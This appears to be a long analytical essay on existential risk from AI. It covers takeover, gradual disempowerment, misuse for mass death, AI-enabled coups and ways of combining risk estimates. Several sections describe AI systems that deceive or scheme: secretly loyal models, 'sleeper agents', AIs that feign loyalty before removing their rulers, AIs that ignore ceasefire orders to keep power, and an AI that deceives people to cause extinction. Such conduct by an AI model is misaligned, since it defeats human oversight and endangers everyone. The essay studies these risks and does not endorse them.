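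How much the chance of a good future after an AI takeover lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on how catastrophe is defined. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that the AI systems would create a future as good as the one we could otherwise expect, and an 80% chance that the future they created would be worthless. If a catastrophe means value actually lost, this person should assign Carlsmith's last premise a probability of 80%. If it means a loss of expected value above a threshold α, the takeover removes 80% of that value, so the probability should be 100% if α is 50% and zero if α is 90%. With Carlsmith's other figures, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 would be 4.3%, 5.4% or zero, respectively.

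Carlsmith also replies that if humanity shares power with AI, it should choose to do so deliberately and with full knowledge. He fears that AI systems will force this on us before we understand what is at stake. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule the machines they build. He thinks sharing power, especially with conscious and cooperative AI, may ultimately be the right thing to do, and that some systems may have just claims to political rights.

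This is a good reason to prevent a takeover, but it supports the premise about catastrophe only indirectly, because successors who took power by force could still lead excellent lives. The lack of choice reduces the expected value of the future if it makes a good result less likely, as it surely does, or if governing ourselves is a large part of what makes our future worth having. People disagree about how much self-government matters. A probability of 95% seems high for such an unsettled question, although halving it would lower Carlsmith's 5% only to about 2.6%.

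### Survival in the centuries after a takeover

Greenblatt's estimate of extinction covers 300 years. People might survive that long under AI rule and die out later, and two economists, Growiec and Prettner, model this possibility. They use "takeover" more broadly than Carlsmith does, to mean that AI makes the most important decisions and humans can't interfere, even if people handed over the decisions voluntarily. In their model, a takeover leads to the best future if the AI has good goals and can correct its mistakes. The danger is that one of these conditions fails, perhaps long after humans have lost the power to step in.

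Let m(t) be the extinction hazard t years after the takeover, which is roughly the chance per year of dying out at that time, for a humanity that has survived until then. The probability M(t) that humans are still alive after t years is

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

The integral adds up the hazard over all the years so far, and the exponential turns this sum into a probability of survival. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the sum after a century is 0.1, so the chance of survival is e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%. The chance falls to about 37% after a thousand years and to less than 0.01% after ten thousand.

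The chance of surviving indefinitely, which Growiec and Prettner write as M∞, is the limit of M(t) as t grows. Any constant hazard m, however small, makes M∞ zero, and the expected survival time is 1/m, or a thousand years in this example. M∞ is above zero only if the hazard falls fast enough for the total hazard over all time to be finite. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and decays at a rate of 2% a year, this total is 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, so M∞ is e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61%.

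Growiec and Prettner describe several ways an AI could keep this hazard above zero without having a goal of harming anyone. An AI with too narrow a goal might supply most of what people consume but give no weight to, say, fresh water or oxygen. People's chance of survival would stay at 100% until somebody, or the AI itself, invented a way to produce the other goods without that resource, and would then fall to zero. Alternatively, the AI might stop working and leave people dependent on factories that no human can operate.

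The hazard can also rise with economic growth, through pollution, dangerous new technologies or the psychological effects of living without any purpose. In one version of the model it increases with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, the hazard then grows in a straight line, and humanity's expected survival time (with starting consumption set to 1) is

√(π ÷ 2εg),

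where ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard. With an invented ε of 0.0001, growth of 5% a year gives an expected 560 years and growth of 30% gives 229. Faster growth shortens humanity's life because dangers accumulate sooner.

In a simpler version, a takeover causes immediate extinction with probability p₃ if the AI is misaligned. An AI that starts out aligned still has a probability p₄ of being unable to correct its goals and causing extinction later. The chance of long-run survival is therefore (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄). If each probability is 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the takeover itself and a 64% chance of surviving in the long run.

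The assumption that misalignment kills everyone at once is much more pessimistic than Greenblatt's estimate of 25%. But the model may be too optimistic in another way, because M(t) measures only whether humans are alive. A comfortable but powerless population that faced no hazard would get a perfect score. If every human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, M∞ is an upper limit on the chance of avoiding one after a takeover, and the true chance may be far lower.

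Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a small, steady risk from any source makes extinction certain in the end. The risk under AI rule should therefore be compared with the risk people would face if they stayed in charge, which also isn't zero. An AI that prevented nuclear war and pandemics could lower the total risk.

Growiec and Prettner also ask when it would be worth accepting extinction in exchange for faster economic growth. They compare AI rule with a human-run economy that grows by 1.75% a year and faces no extinction risk. If AI raised growth to 30%, a planner with a 3% discount rate and fairly typical attitudes to risk would accept certain extinction, as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At that discount rate, a benefit 196 years away counts for only about 0.3% as much as the same benefit today. The planner would therefore judge welfare to be higher in a scenario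 that is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's, Ord's or Greaves's definitions. With no discounting, the planner would reject AI rule followed by certain extinction.

### Accumulating harms

Growiec and Prettner's account of rising side effects borrows a distinction from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that superintelligent AI would cause abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. On her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, AI would cause many smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

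A modest trigger, such as a financial shock or cyberattack that a healthy society would survive, might bring down a society whose voters no longer believed any news, whose courts had lost their authority and whose economy depended on a few fragile systems. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the harms that converge in Kasirzadeh's main scenario: manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

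Researchers have usually treated such harms as a separate subject from existential risk. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about extinction, he told CNN that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the harms AI already does, and that hers were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, researchers who study present harms and those who study extinction are partly studying the same danger, and work on disinformation or surveillance can reduce existential risk.

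Her hypothesis is much easier to accept as a possibility than as a forecast. Societies have survived financial crises, propaganda and mass unemployment, often several at once, and a collapse would have to be worldwide and permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. She says the harms must cross critical thresholds but leaves others to find them. Until someone does, it is hard to tell whether a given loss of trust has brought such a catastrophe closer or has just made life worse.

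### Gradual disempowerment

Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it may appear to thrive in the one Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and we have never seen what happens when that need disappears.

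In the United States, human labour receives around 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a customer who can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want wages, and who can pay for it because she has done useful work herself. If AI does the work more cheaply at every stage, most of the money no longer goes to workers. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, they also lose their influence as customers.

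Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI systems. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to one that lets AI systems decide in seconds. Expectations speed up the process, because students and employers have little reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over. The process does not require any AI system to plot against anyone, and each person who hands over a task may have a sensible reason.

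The same process weakens governments, which could in theory step in. A state that raises most of its revenue by taxing AI companies' profits depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of their gains on changing laws and public opinion, which brings further gains. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't expect people to stop the process just because they notice it. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it, and think that making individual AI systems obey their designers would not be enough.

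They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their share of influence. If the economy grows a hundredfold while human income doubles, everyone is better off, but humans direct 2% of the economy instead of all of it. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path, in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of paid work, and people then can't afford to survive. It suggests focusing on how society integrates AI and whether people's needs are met.

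Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction, which makes it an existential catastrophe on most definitions. Relative disempowerment is a more doubtful case. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. They imagine an economy devoted almost entirely to calculations that mean nothing to humans. Their argument has the same problem as Carlsmith's last premise. The 98% of the economy that humans no longer direct is a loss only if the AI systems use it for something of little value, or if human control matters for its own sake.

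Carlsmith's estimate doesn't include a gradual handover unless misaligned AI systems also seek power, but his remarks about choice still apply. People may take every step of the handover voluntarily, yet nobody decides on the whole, and hardly anyone fully knows where the steps lead when taking one.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička thinks both gradual accounts include social feedback that makes each problem worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, but leave out feedback that slows it down. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards disaster without reflecting on what was happening or fighting about it. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door to argue that an invention makes something possible, but people still decide whether to do it.

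Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they expect. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could similarly produce mass movements, bans or political upheaval before AI itself had changed much. He calls such a rupture a "social singularity". The calls for a moratorium and the public resignations of 2026 are small examples of people acting on their expectations of AI.

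Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, so the charge that gradual accounts ignore it is partly unfair to them. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. A country that declines to hand more control to AI may find that neighbours who did so have become richer and better armed. But they haven't shown that this pressure would outweigh resistance everywhere. They explain why each source of resistance tends to weaken, but not how strong it is to begin with.

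Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but it doesn't necessarily mean the future is safer. Social conflict might stop a dangerous handover, but a violent struggle over AI between classes or states could also be one of the shocks that Kasirzadeh fears.

### A catastrophe that nobody can date

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in sum. Kasirzadeh quotes this as an example of the decisive view. Her own scenario does include a distinct event, the final collapse, but most of the damage would have come before it, as it did before the supervolcano in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's first example. Gradual disempowerment may contain no such event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise describes gradual loss of control as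 having no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

Greaves's formula also works poorly here, because it compares the expected value of the future with what that value would be given some event. Suppose the future's expected value falls by about 7.4% every year for sixty years, from 100 to 1. No single year's events come close to qualifying as an existential catastrophe, even with the lower threshold of 50%, yet together they remove 99% of the expected value.

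The obvious remedy is to treat the whole process as one event, or to compare the expected value at two dates, as Greaves's version based on objective chances does. The result then depends on which dates one picks. In this example, every ten-year period removes about 54% of the remaining value, so with a threshold of 50% humanity suffers six existential catastrophes in a row. With a threshold of 90%, a single catastrophe takes a little more than thirty years. There may therefore be no good answer to when the catastrophe happened, though the loss is just as real.

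Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which fits the gradual route better than his remark about a single event does. But that point may be a period of decades in which recovery goes from likely to difficult to hopeless. People living through it may not notice, because, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, growth and apparent prosperity could hide the shift in power. If people's evidence looked good throughout, the expected value calculated from it might not fall until it was too late, as in Greaves's case of the secret lock-in. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, but for this kind of catastrophe a definition based on objective chances better identifies when the loss occurs.

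Risk modellers can avoid part of the difficulty by estimating the probability of a state of affairs instead of an event. For example, they could estimate the probability that by 2100 humans would be unable to take back control of their economies and governments even if most of them wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on measuring how far disempowerment has gone, and figures such as labour's share of income would help. But these figures show how much influence people have, not whether they could regain what they have lost. A country where labour earns 5% of income might still be able to reverse course if its government answered to voters, while one where labour earns 30% might not. The most direct test would be for people to take back some important function from AI systems, at a time when failure would not be disastrous, and see whether they can still run it.

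## From human-caused disaster to existential catastrophe

An AI system that does exactly what people tell it to can still contribute to an existential catastrophe if they tell it to do something terrible. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* reviews such scenarios, excluding any in which AI systems clearly act against their operators' decisions. He starts from a 2019 survey that asked researchers how likely various AI catastrophes were. Based on the median answers, war, deliberate misuse and an open "other" category together made up about 40% of the probability. The researchers had low confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 out of 7.

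The scenarios differ in who does the harm and in how humanity loses its future. Either most people die, or a few people gain permanent control over everyone else.

| Who does it | Mass death | Permanent rule by a few |
|---|---|---|
| A state | A great-power war with weapons that AI helped to develop | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him |
| A non-state group | A terrorist group releases an engineered pathogen | The heads of an AI company secretly make its systems loyal to themselves |

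Martin considers war the most serious threat, because wars have caused enormous destruction before and he can name AI technologies that might make them more likely or more deadly. He thinks permanent totalitarian rule would also be very damaging but finds it less plausible, because totalitarian states have been rare. In a third group of scenarios, which he calls "decay", AI makes civilisation more fragile through unrest, unreliable systems or lost trust. He finds decay very plausible but rarely existential by itself. The exception is a world where small groups can easily get weapons of mass destruction, which he thinks may be as dangerous as war. He describes all these ratings as initial intuitions.

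### Intent and capability

Five things have to happen before an attack becomes an existential catastrophe through mass death. Somebody has to intend great harm, or be reckless enough to risk it, and they need the means to cause it. The harm has to be able to reach most of the world's population, defences such as vaccines and quarantine have to fail, and the survivors have to fail to recover. The first four are enough for a global catastrophe. If they had a combined probability of 1%, and survivors failed to recover in one case out of ten, the probability of an existential catastrophe by this route would be 0.1%. (These figures are invented.)

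Governments have the greatest means, but they usually want things they couldn't have if everyone died, such as territory or their own survival. Martin notes that states have little interest in biological weapons because the weapons have limited tactical use. But leading states ran major biological weapons programmes in the past, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes. Still, a state seems more likely to cause mass death through a war that escalates further than anyone wanted than through a plan to kill everyone.

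A terrorist group might want mass death for its own sake. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to wipe out everyone except its several thousand members. It tried to make a biological weapon and carried out local attacks with nerve agents. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects such groups to be rare, but he warns that advances in biology reduce the money, skill and equipment an attacker needs. Groups like Aum have been limited mainly by their lack of capability, so AI could make the most difference by increasing it.

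Martin thinks AI could increase the danger from biological weapons and cyberattacks soonest, because both depend heavily on software and knowledge. He expects autonomous drones, automated military command and faster weapons research to take more than five years, since armies are slow to buy new equipment. New kinds of nuclear or space-based weapons would take even longer.

Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, is more optimistic about cyberattacks, arguing that AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Cheap AI labour makes it affordable to fix faulty software, and a small hospital could have AI agents watching its network day and night. Attackers may gain an advantage in the short run if they adopt AI first. The essay is less sure about biology, where attackers also have to obtain materials,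 produce a weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing. But lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle to making biological weapons than other weapons of mass destruction, and AI can supply knowledge.

### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous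 requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

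After the trial, Hong and colleagues saw how few people had finished and decided to pool the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI hinders people. This is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned before the trial.

Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners had little chance of spotting the errors.

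These results don't rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old. The participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might get much more from the same models. On the other hand, the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials in secret or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

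AI companies have to make similar judgements about their newest models because, as Windows on Theory notes, many of their safety policies cover catastrophic biological and cyber misuse. Even if a company found that its model could help an attacker, that wouldn't show how many people want to attack, whether defences would hold or whether the survivors would recover.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

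*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, examines whether an attacker with the means to kill on a vast scale could kill everybody. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They assumed an AI with the goal of killing everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

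| Hazard | What the RAND team concluded | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction, even with every warhead in the world | People are too numerous and live too far apart, and there are too few warheads to poison all farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | Possible, but the team couldn't tell how likely | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to reach them |
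| Deliberate heating of the climate with very potent gases | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear what AI would add | Someone would have to make the gases on an industrial scale and hide it from the rest of the world |

Vermeer adds that ordinary climate change, even if AI accelerated it, would leave some places habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's overall conclusion that extinction isn't plausible in any of the three cases unless someone deliberately tries to cause it. Combining several methods would make extinction more likely, because each method wouldn't need to be as thorough.

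The RAND team listed four things its hypothetical AI would need: the goal of extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep working after its human maintainers had died. If people use AI to carry out the attack, they supply the goal themselves and may already control some of the systems. But the fourth requirement still applies. Killing the last isolated communities would take time, so the attackers would have to survive long enough to finish the attack or leave behind machines that could finish it. Attackers who plan to survive, as Aum's members did, are not aiming at complete extinction.

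These findings are more reassuring about people than about superintelligence. The RAND team considered methods humans already understand, but a much more intelligent opponent could have strategies the other side has never thought of, as Windows on Theory observes about contests between unequal players. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* criticises the study, but one reader replied that the criticism needed a concrete example. Requiring an example favours the sceptics if a superintelligence would use methods nobody has imagined. Terrorists using AI as an adviser are closer to the case the RAND team examined, at least until the AI's advice becomes much better than that of human experts.

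Experts still disagree about the risk from engineered pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie and Millett considered extinction from such pathogens extremely unlikely, while Ord put the risk from them at 1 in 30 over the next century. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites criticism that Ord's figure is too high. Some of the difference may arise because Ord's definition of the outcome includes more than extinction.

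Better defences could reduce deaths from a pathogen whether or not it is capable of killing everyone. Windows on Theory recommends early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Having AI models refuse dangerous requests would mainly delay misuse, because freely available models will probably offer similar help eventually. Most of these measures would also help against natural pandemics, so a government can justify them without settling the dispute about extinction.

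### Whether the survivors would recover

If extinction is so hard to cause, most disasters that kill billions of people will leave survivors, and whether these disasters are existential depends on what the survivors can rebuild. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight. That would still leave around 3 billion people alive. Another team predicts much less smoke and milder effects.

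Far smaller numbers might be enough to restart civilisation. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000. Those survivors would have to multiply ten thousandfold to return to 8 billion. This would take about 930 years at a growth rate of 1% a year, or about 9,200 years at 0.1%, which is closer to the rate before industrialisation.

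Even 9,200 years is a short delay compared with humanity's possible future, provided that nothing else wipes out the survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, from the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year. Over 9,200 years this adds up to about 1% at most. The estimate may apply better to a post-collapse world than to ours, because our ancestors also lived in small, scattered groups without global supply chains.

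The survivors would also inherit advantages that the first farmers lacked, such as domesticated crops and animals, refined metal, books, and the knowledge that engines and vaccines are possible. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so it doesn't seem to have depended on a single stroke of luck.

But the dangers left behind by the disaster could be much worse than natural ones. The Sociable reports that the RAND team warned that a viable surviving population could still face a high risk of extinction because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. A pathogen might keep circulating, and potent greenhouse gases can stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. In one of Martin's scenarios, millions of people have the means to make weapons of mass destruction, and each new round of attacks makes rebuilding harder. Earlier generations have also used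 up much of the easily reached coal and oil, so a second industrial revolution might be slower or need a different source of energy.

Past disasters are only partly comparable to a worldwide collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. Descendants of the survivors are alive today, which shows that a population can survive such a loss. But colonists conquered many indigenous societies at the same time, so we can't tell from this case how far those societies would have recovered on their own. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no outsiders to conquer or help the survivors.

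A civilisation that regained its population after a disaster might still be more violent or less free than ours. Humanity would then have lost something of value, even if it eventually reached the same level of technology. The rebuilt civilisation might also turn out better than ours, and nobody knows which is more likely.

On balance, the arguments suggest that humanity would probably recover from losing half or even nine-tenths of its people, but there is much less support for such confidence if only a few thousand survived. Under Greaves's formula, if recovery restores everything and failure leaves a future worth nothing, a disaster is existential only if the chance of recovery is below 50% for an α of 50%, or below 10% for an α of 90%. At either threshold, a nuclear war after which people had a 70% chance of rebuilding would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, even though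 it would remove 30% of the future's expected value.

### How AI could let a few people rule permanently

People could also use AI to establish a lasting dictatorship, which Ord classifies as unrecoverable dystopia. The dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe also limits dictators, since soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak documents or resign, and workers can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this constraint, because AI systems could do all these jobs while obeying a single person. After taking power, a ruler could even replace the allies who helped him.

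The report describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. In the most overt, leaders build AI systems that are loyal to them personally. For example, a country under pressure from a rival might rush to buy military robots. The builders train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying what to do when the two conflict. When the president gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey.

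The head of an AI company whose engineers are mostly AI systems could also tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the one after it, and eventually a compromised system might control weapons that had passed every security test. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

In the third case, a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves. They could use it to design weapons, hack into an army's autonomous systems or plan a political campaign that no opponent could match. They might not need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

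The coups report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts, and the first two routes also require armies or governments to rely on such systems. But less capable AI might already reduce the number of people a plot needs. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, could help a smaller group disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. It also says that other developers will probably catch up quickly, which would make it harder for one group to keep such abilities to itself. Disrupting a state is also much easier than governing it.

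Martin's doubts about totalitarianism only partly answer the coups report. He has seen no good evidence that AI would give totalitarian societies an extreme advantage over free ones. The coups report's argument doesn't depend on such an advantage, since a small group could seize control of a successful democracy from within. The rarity of past dictatorships is also less reassuring if it resulted partly from rulers' need for cooperation, because AI might remove that need.

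It is less clear whether safeguards could work. Forethought recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and giving many independent groups access to the best systems. A Windows on Theory essay expresses doubt that AI systems can be relied on to refuse to take part in a coup. A human official can learn what is happening from the news or a neighbour, but an AI system on a classified network might have no way of knowing that its task was part of a plot. The essay therefore argues for relying more on human oversight, and for giving legislators, courts, journalists and citizens strong AI systems of their own.

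Such openness can conflict with the measures against mass death. Restricting access to powerful models hinders terrorists but concentrates power among the few who have access. Martin describes an alliance of democracies that introduces surveillance because of a real danger from engineered weapons. The emergency powers gradually become permanent and the alliance becomes a totalitarian state, through steps that a government considering only deaths might approve.

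A successful coup, too, would be an existential catastrophe only if the regime came to control most of the world or its future, lasted, and destroyed most of the future's potential value. Forethought explains how the first two conditions might be met. A country far ahead in AI could dominate all the others, and a ruler could instruct AI systems to pursue his goals long after his death. How bad the result would be depends on what the ruler wants.

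### Whether rule by a human would be worse than rule by AI

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, questions the common assumption that a human dictator would at least be better than a misaligned AI. He argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards, and that current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people are. If future systems resemble today's models, an AI might live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. The newsletter version from Forethought mentions that future systems could be less nice, because developers will increasingly train them to complete economically valuable tasks and devote a smaller share of training to making them helpful, honest and harmless.

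However, an AI system that takes over has done something its developers tried to prevent, so its values are probably worse than those of a typical AI. A person who takes over the world is likewise probably more ruthless than a typical person. A comment on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* points out that this selection effect could differ between the two cases, because we know much less about what future AI systems will value.

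Suppose, using invented scores, that humans' values average 50 out of 100 and typically vary by 10 points, while possible AI values average 60 but typically vary by 30. If those who take over tend to score below their group's average by twice its typical variation, the human scores 50 − 20 = 30 and the AI scores 60 − 60 = 0. The AI's expected score is therefore higher than the human's before we know that a takeover has happened, but much lower afterward. If AI values varied by only 10 points, the AI would still score higher after a takeover, 40 to 30.

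Readers also disagreed about how new the question was. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had already considered it and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. The same commenter noticed that others were reading the title as a stronger claim than Davidson's, which is only that a human takeover *might* be worse.

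A world ruled by a human dictator may be more likely to contain something worthwhile than one ruled by an AI, because the dictator's values would be more familiar. He might want friends, art, or a thriving population to admire him, whereas an AI could want something in which humans see no value. But a person can be vengeful or enjoy cruelty. Martin warns that, in the most extreme cases, a permanent totalitarian state could create so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction. Human rule might therefore be less likely than AI rule to destroy most of the future's value but more likely to produce the very worst outcomes, a difference that comparing their average outcomes would miss.

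It seems too early to prefer either kind of takeover. Nobody has observed the values of an AI capable of taking over, and the good behavior of current chatbots is weak evidence about them. Davidson's argument still undermines the idea that a takeover is safe if the AI stays loyal to a person. The forum post announcing the report *AI-enabled coups* describes the danger of such coups as comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected.

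### Mixed cases

Human misuse and loss of control can occur in the same disaster. In Martin's "Catalytic Conflict", Russia's AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and sets off a false alarm. NATO responds with a pre-emptive strike, and the war turns nuclear. His "60 Second War" begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, after which AI-controlled weapons escalate the fighting so fast that they devastate the planet.

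Both count as human-caused disasters, even though AI systems make them much worse. In the first, the system makes an error, but people decide to attack. In the second, commanders recklessly hand over decisions to machines that do roughly what their builders made them to do. Such a war would become an AI takeover if the AI systems ignored a ceasefire order so that they could keep their own power, and nobody could stop them. Speed alone wouldn't make it a takeover.

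Martin's rule is that a case stops being misuse when AI systems clearly and directly go against their operators' decisions. This works well for a single act but not for a sequence of events. Forethought describes plotters who stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup succeeds, but after a while the AI systems remove the new rulers. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks this could easily happen, because the plotters have to trust the AI and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check.

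The classification of a sequence like this depends on whether the AI systems were still following human decisions and who held power when the outcome became irreversible. If the falsely loyal AI systems take over before the human regime has done permanent damage, the existential catastrophe counts as AI takeover, and the coup was a step towards it. If the human rulers have already killed most people and humanity cannot recover, the catastrophe counts as human-caused, whatever the AI systems do to the rulers afterwards. Modellers who put the same future in both categories will count it twice. But safety researchers should still record the coup, because preventing it would have prevented the takeover too.

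## Combining the scenarios into one probability

Another way to avoid counting a future twice is to assign it to whichever scenario happens first. Under this rule, a coup whose plotters later lose power to their own AI systems counts as a human seizure of power. The chance of that later takeover only affects the probability that a coup ends in catastrophe.

Let P(S₁) be the probability that scenario 1 comes first, P(S₂) the same for scenario 2, and so on, and let X be an existential catastrophe. The total is then

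P(X) = P(S₁) × P(X given S₁) + P(S₂) × P(X given S₂) + …

with one term for each scenario. The table works through an example with invented figures. "Human-caused disaster" here means mass death, so that a seizure of power can have its own row.

| What comes first | Probability | Chance of existential catastrophe | Adds to total | Chance of extinction | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 80% | 8% | 30% | 3% |
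| Human-caused disaster | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Human seizure of power | 4% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 19% | | 10.5% | | 3.25% |

A forecaster with these beliefs would report 10.5% under a broad definition of existential catastrophe and 3.25% if only extinction counted, about a threefold difference. The definition also changes which scenarios look important. Seizures of power cause 19% of the existential catastrophes in this example but none of the extinctions, so a government that looked only at extinction would find no reason in these estimates to guard against a coup.

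In the remaining 81% of futures, none of the three scenarios happens. The total of 10.5% is correct only if those futures are completely safe. If 5% of them ended in some other existential catastrophe, such as the irrevocable decision to give up technological progress that Ord describes, the total would rise to 14.6%.

### Overlap and pre-emption

People who estimate the probability of a scenario usually mean the chance that it happens at all, which is higher than the chance that it happens first. Suppose the table's figures were chances of happening at all, and AI systems eventually overthrew half of the human regimes. These futures, 2% of all futures, would then appear in both the takeover row and the seizure row. 80% of them would be counted as catastrophes in the first row and another 50% in the second, which adds up to 130% of them. Counting them only as takeovers lowers the total from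 10.5% to 9.5%.

This error is limited because the total probability must be between the largest contribution, 8%, and the sum, 10.5%, however much the three kinds of catastrophe overlap. Overlap therefore matters most when several scenarios contribute similar amounts.

Readers can't check whether categories overlap unless they know what each one covers. For example, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI at 1 in 10 over the next century. The label alone doesn't make clear whether that includes a gradual handover of power, or a war that a faulty AI system helped to start. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers were only meant to show the right order of magnitude.

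One scenario can also pre-empt another. Imagine that a specialist in AI puts the chance of a catastrophic takeover this century at 60%, assuming that nothing else goes wrong first. A specialist in war, making the same assumption about her own subject, puts the chance of a war that permanently ends civilisation at 50%. Adding these gives an impossible 110%. If the two dangers are independent, both would be on their way in 30% of futures, and whichever came first would prevent the other. The chance that at least one happens is

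1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

If the takeover and the war are equally likely to come first when both are on their way, the takeover comes first in 45% of all futures and the war in 35%. But preventing every such war would lower the total by only 20 points, from 80% to 60%, because takeovers would happen in many of the futures that war would otherwise have ended. *A critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematical treatment of combined risks for highlighting counterintuitive results like this one. The effect is small when all the probabilities are low, as in the table, but it matters at the higher probabilities that pessimists about AI give.

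### Shared causes and long chains

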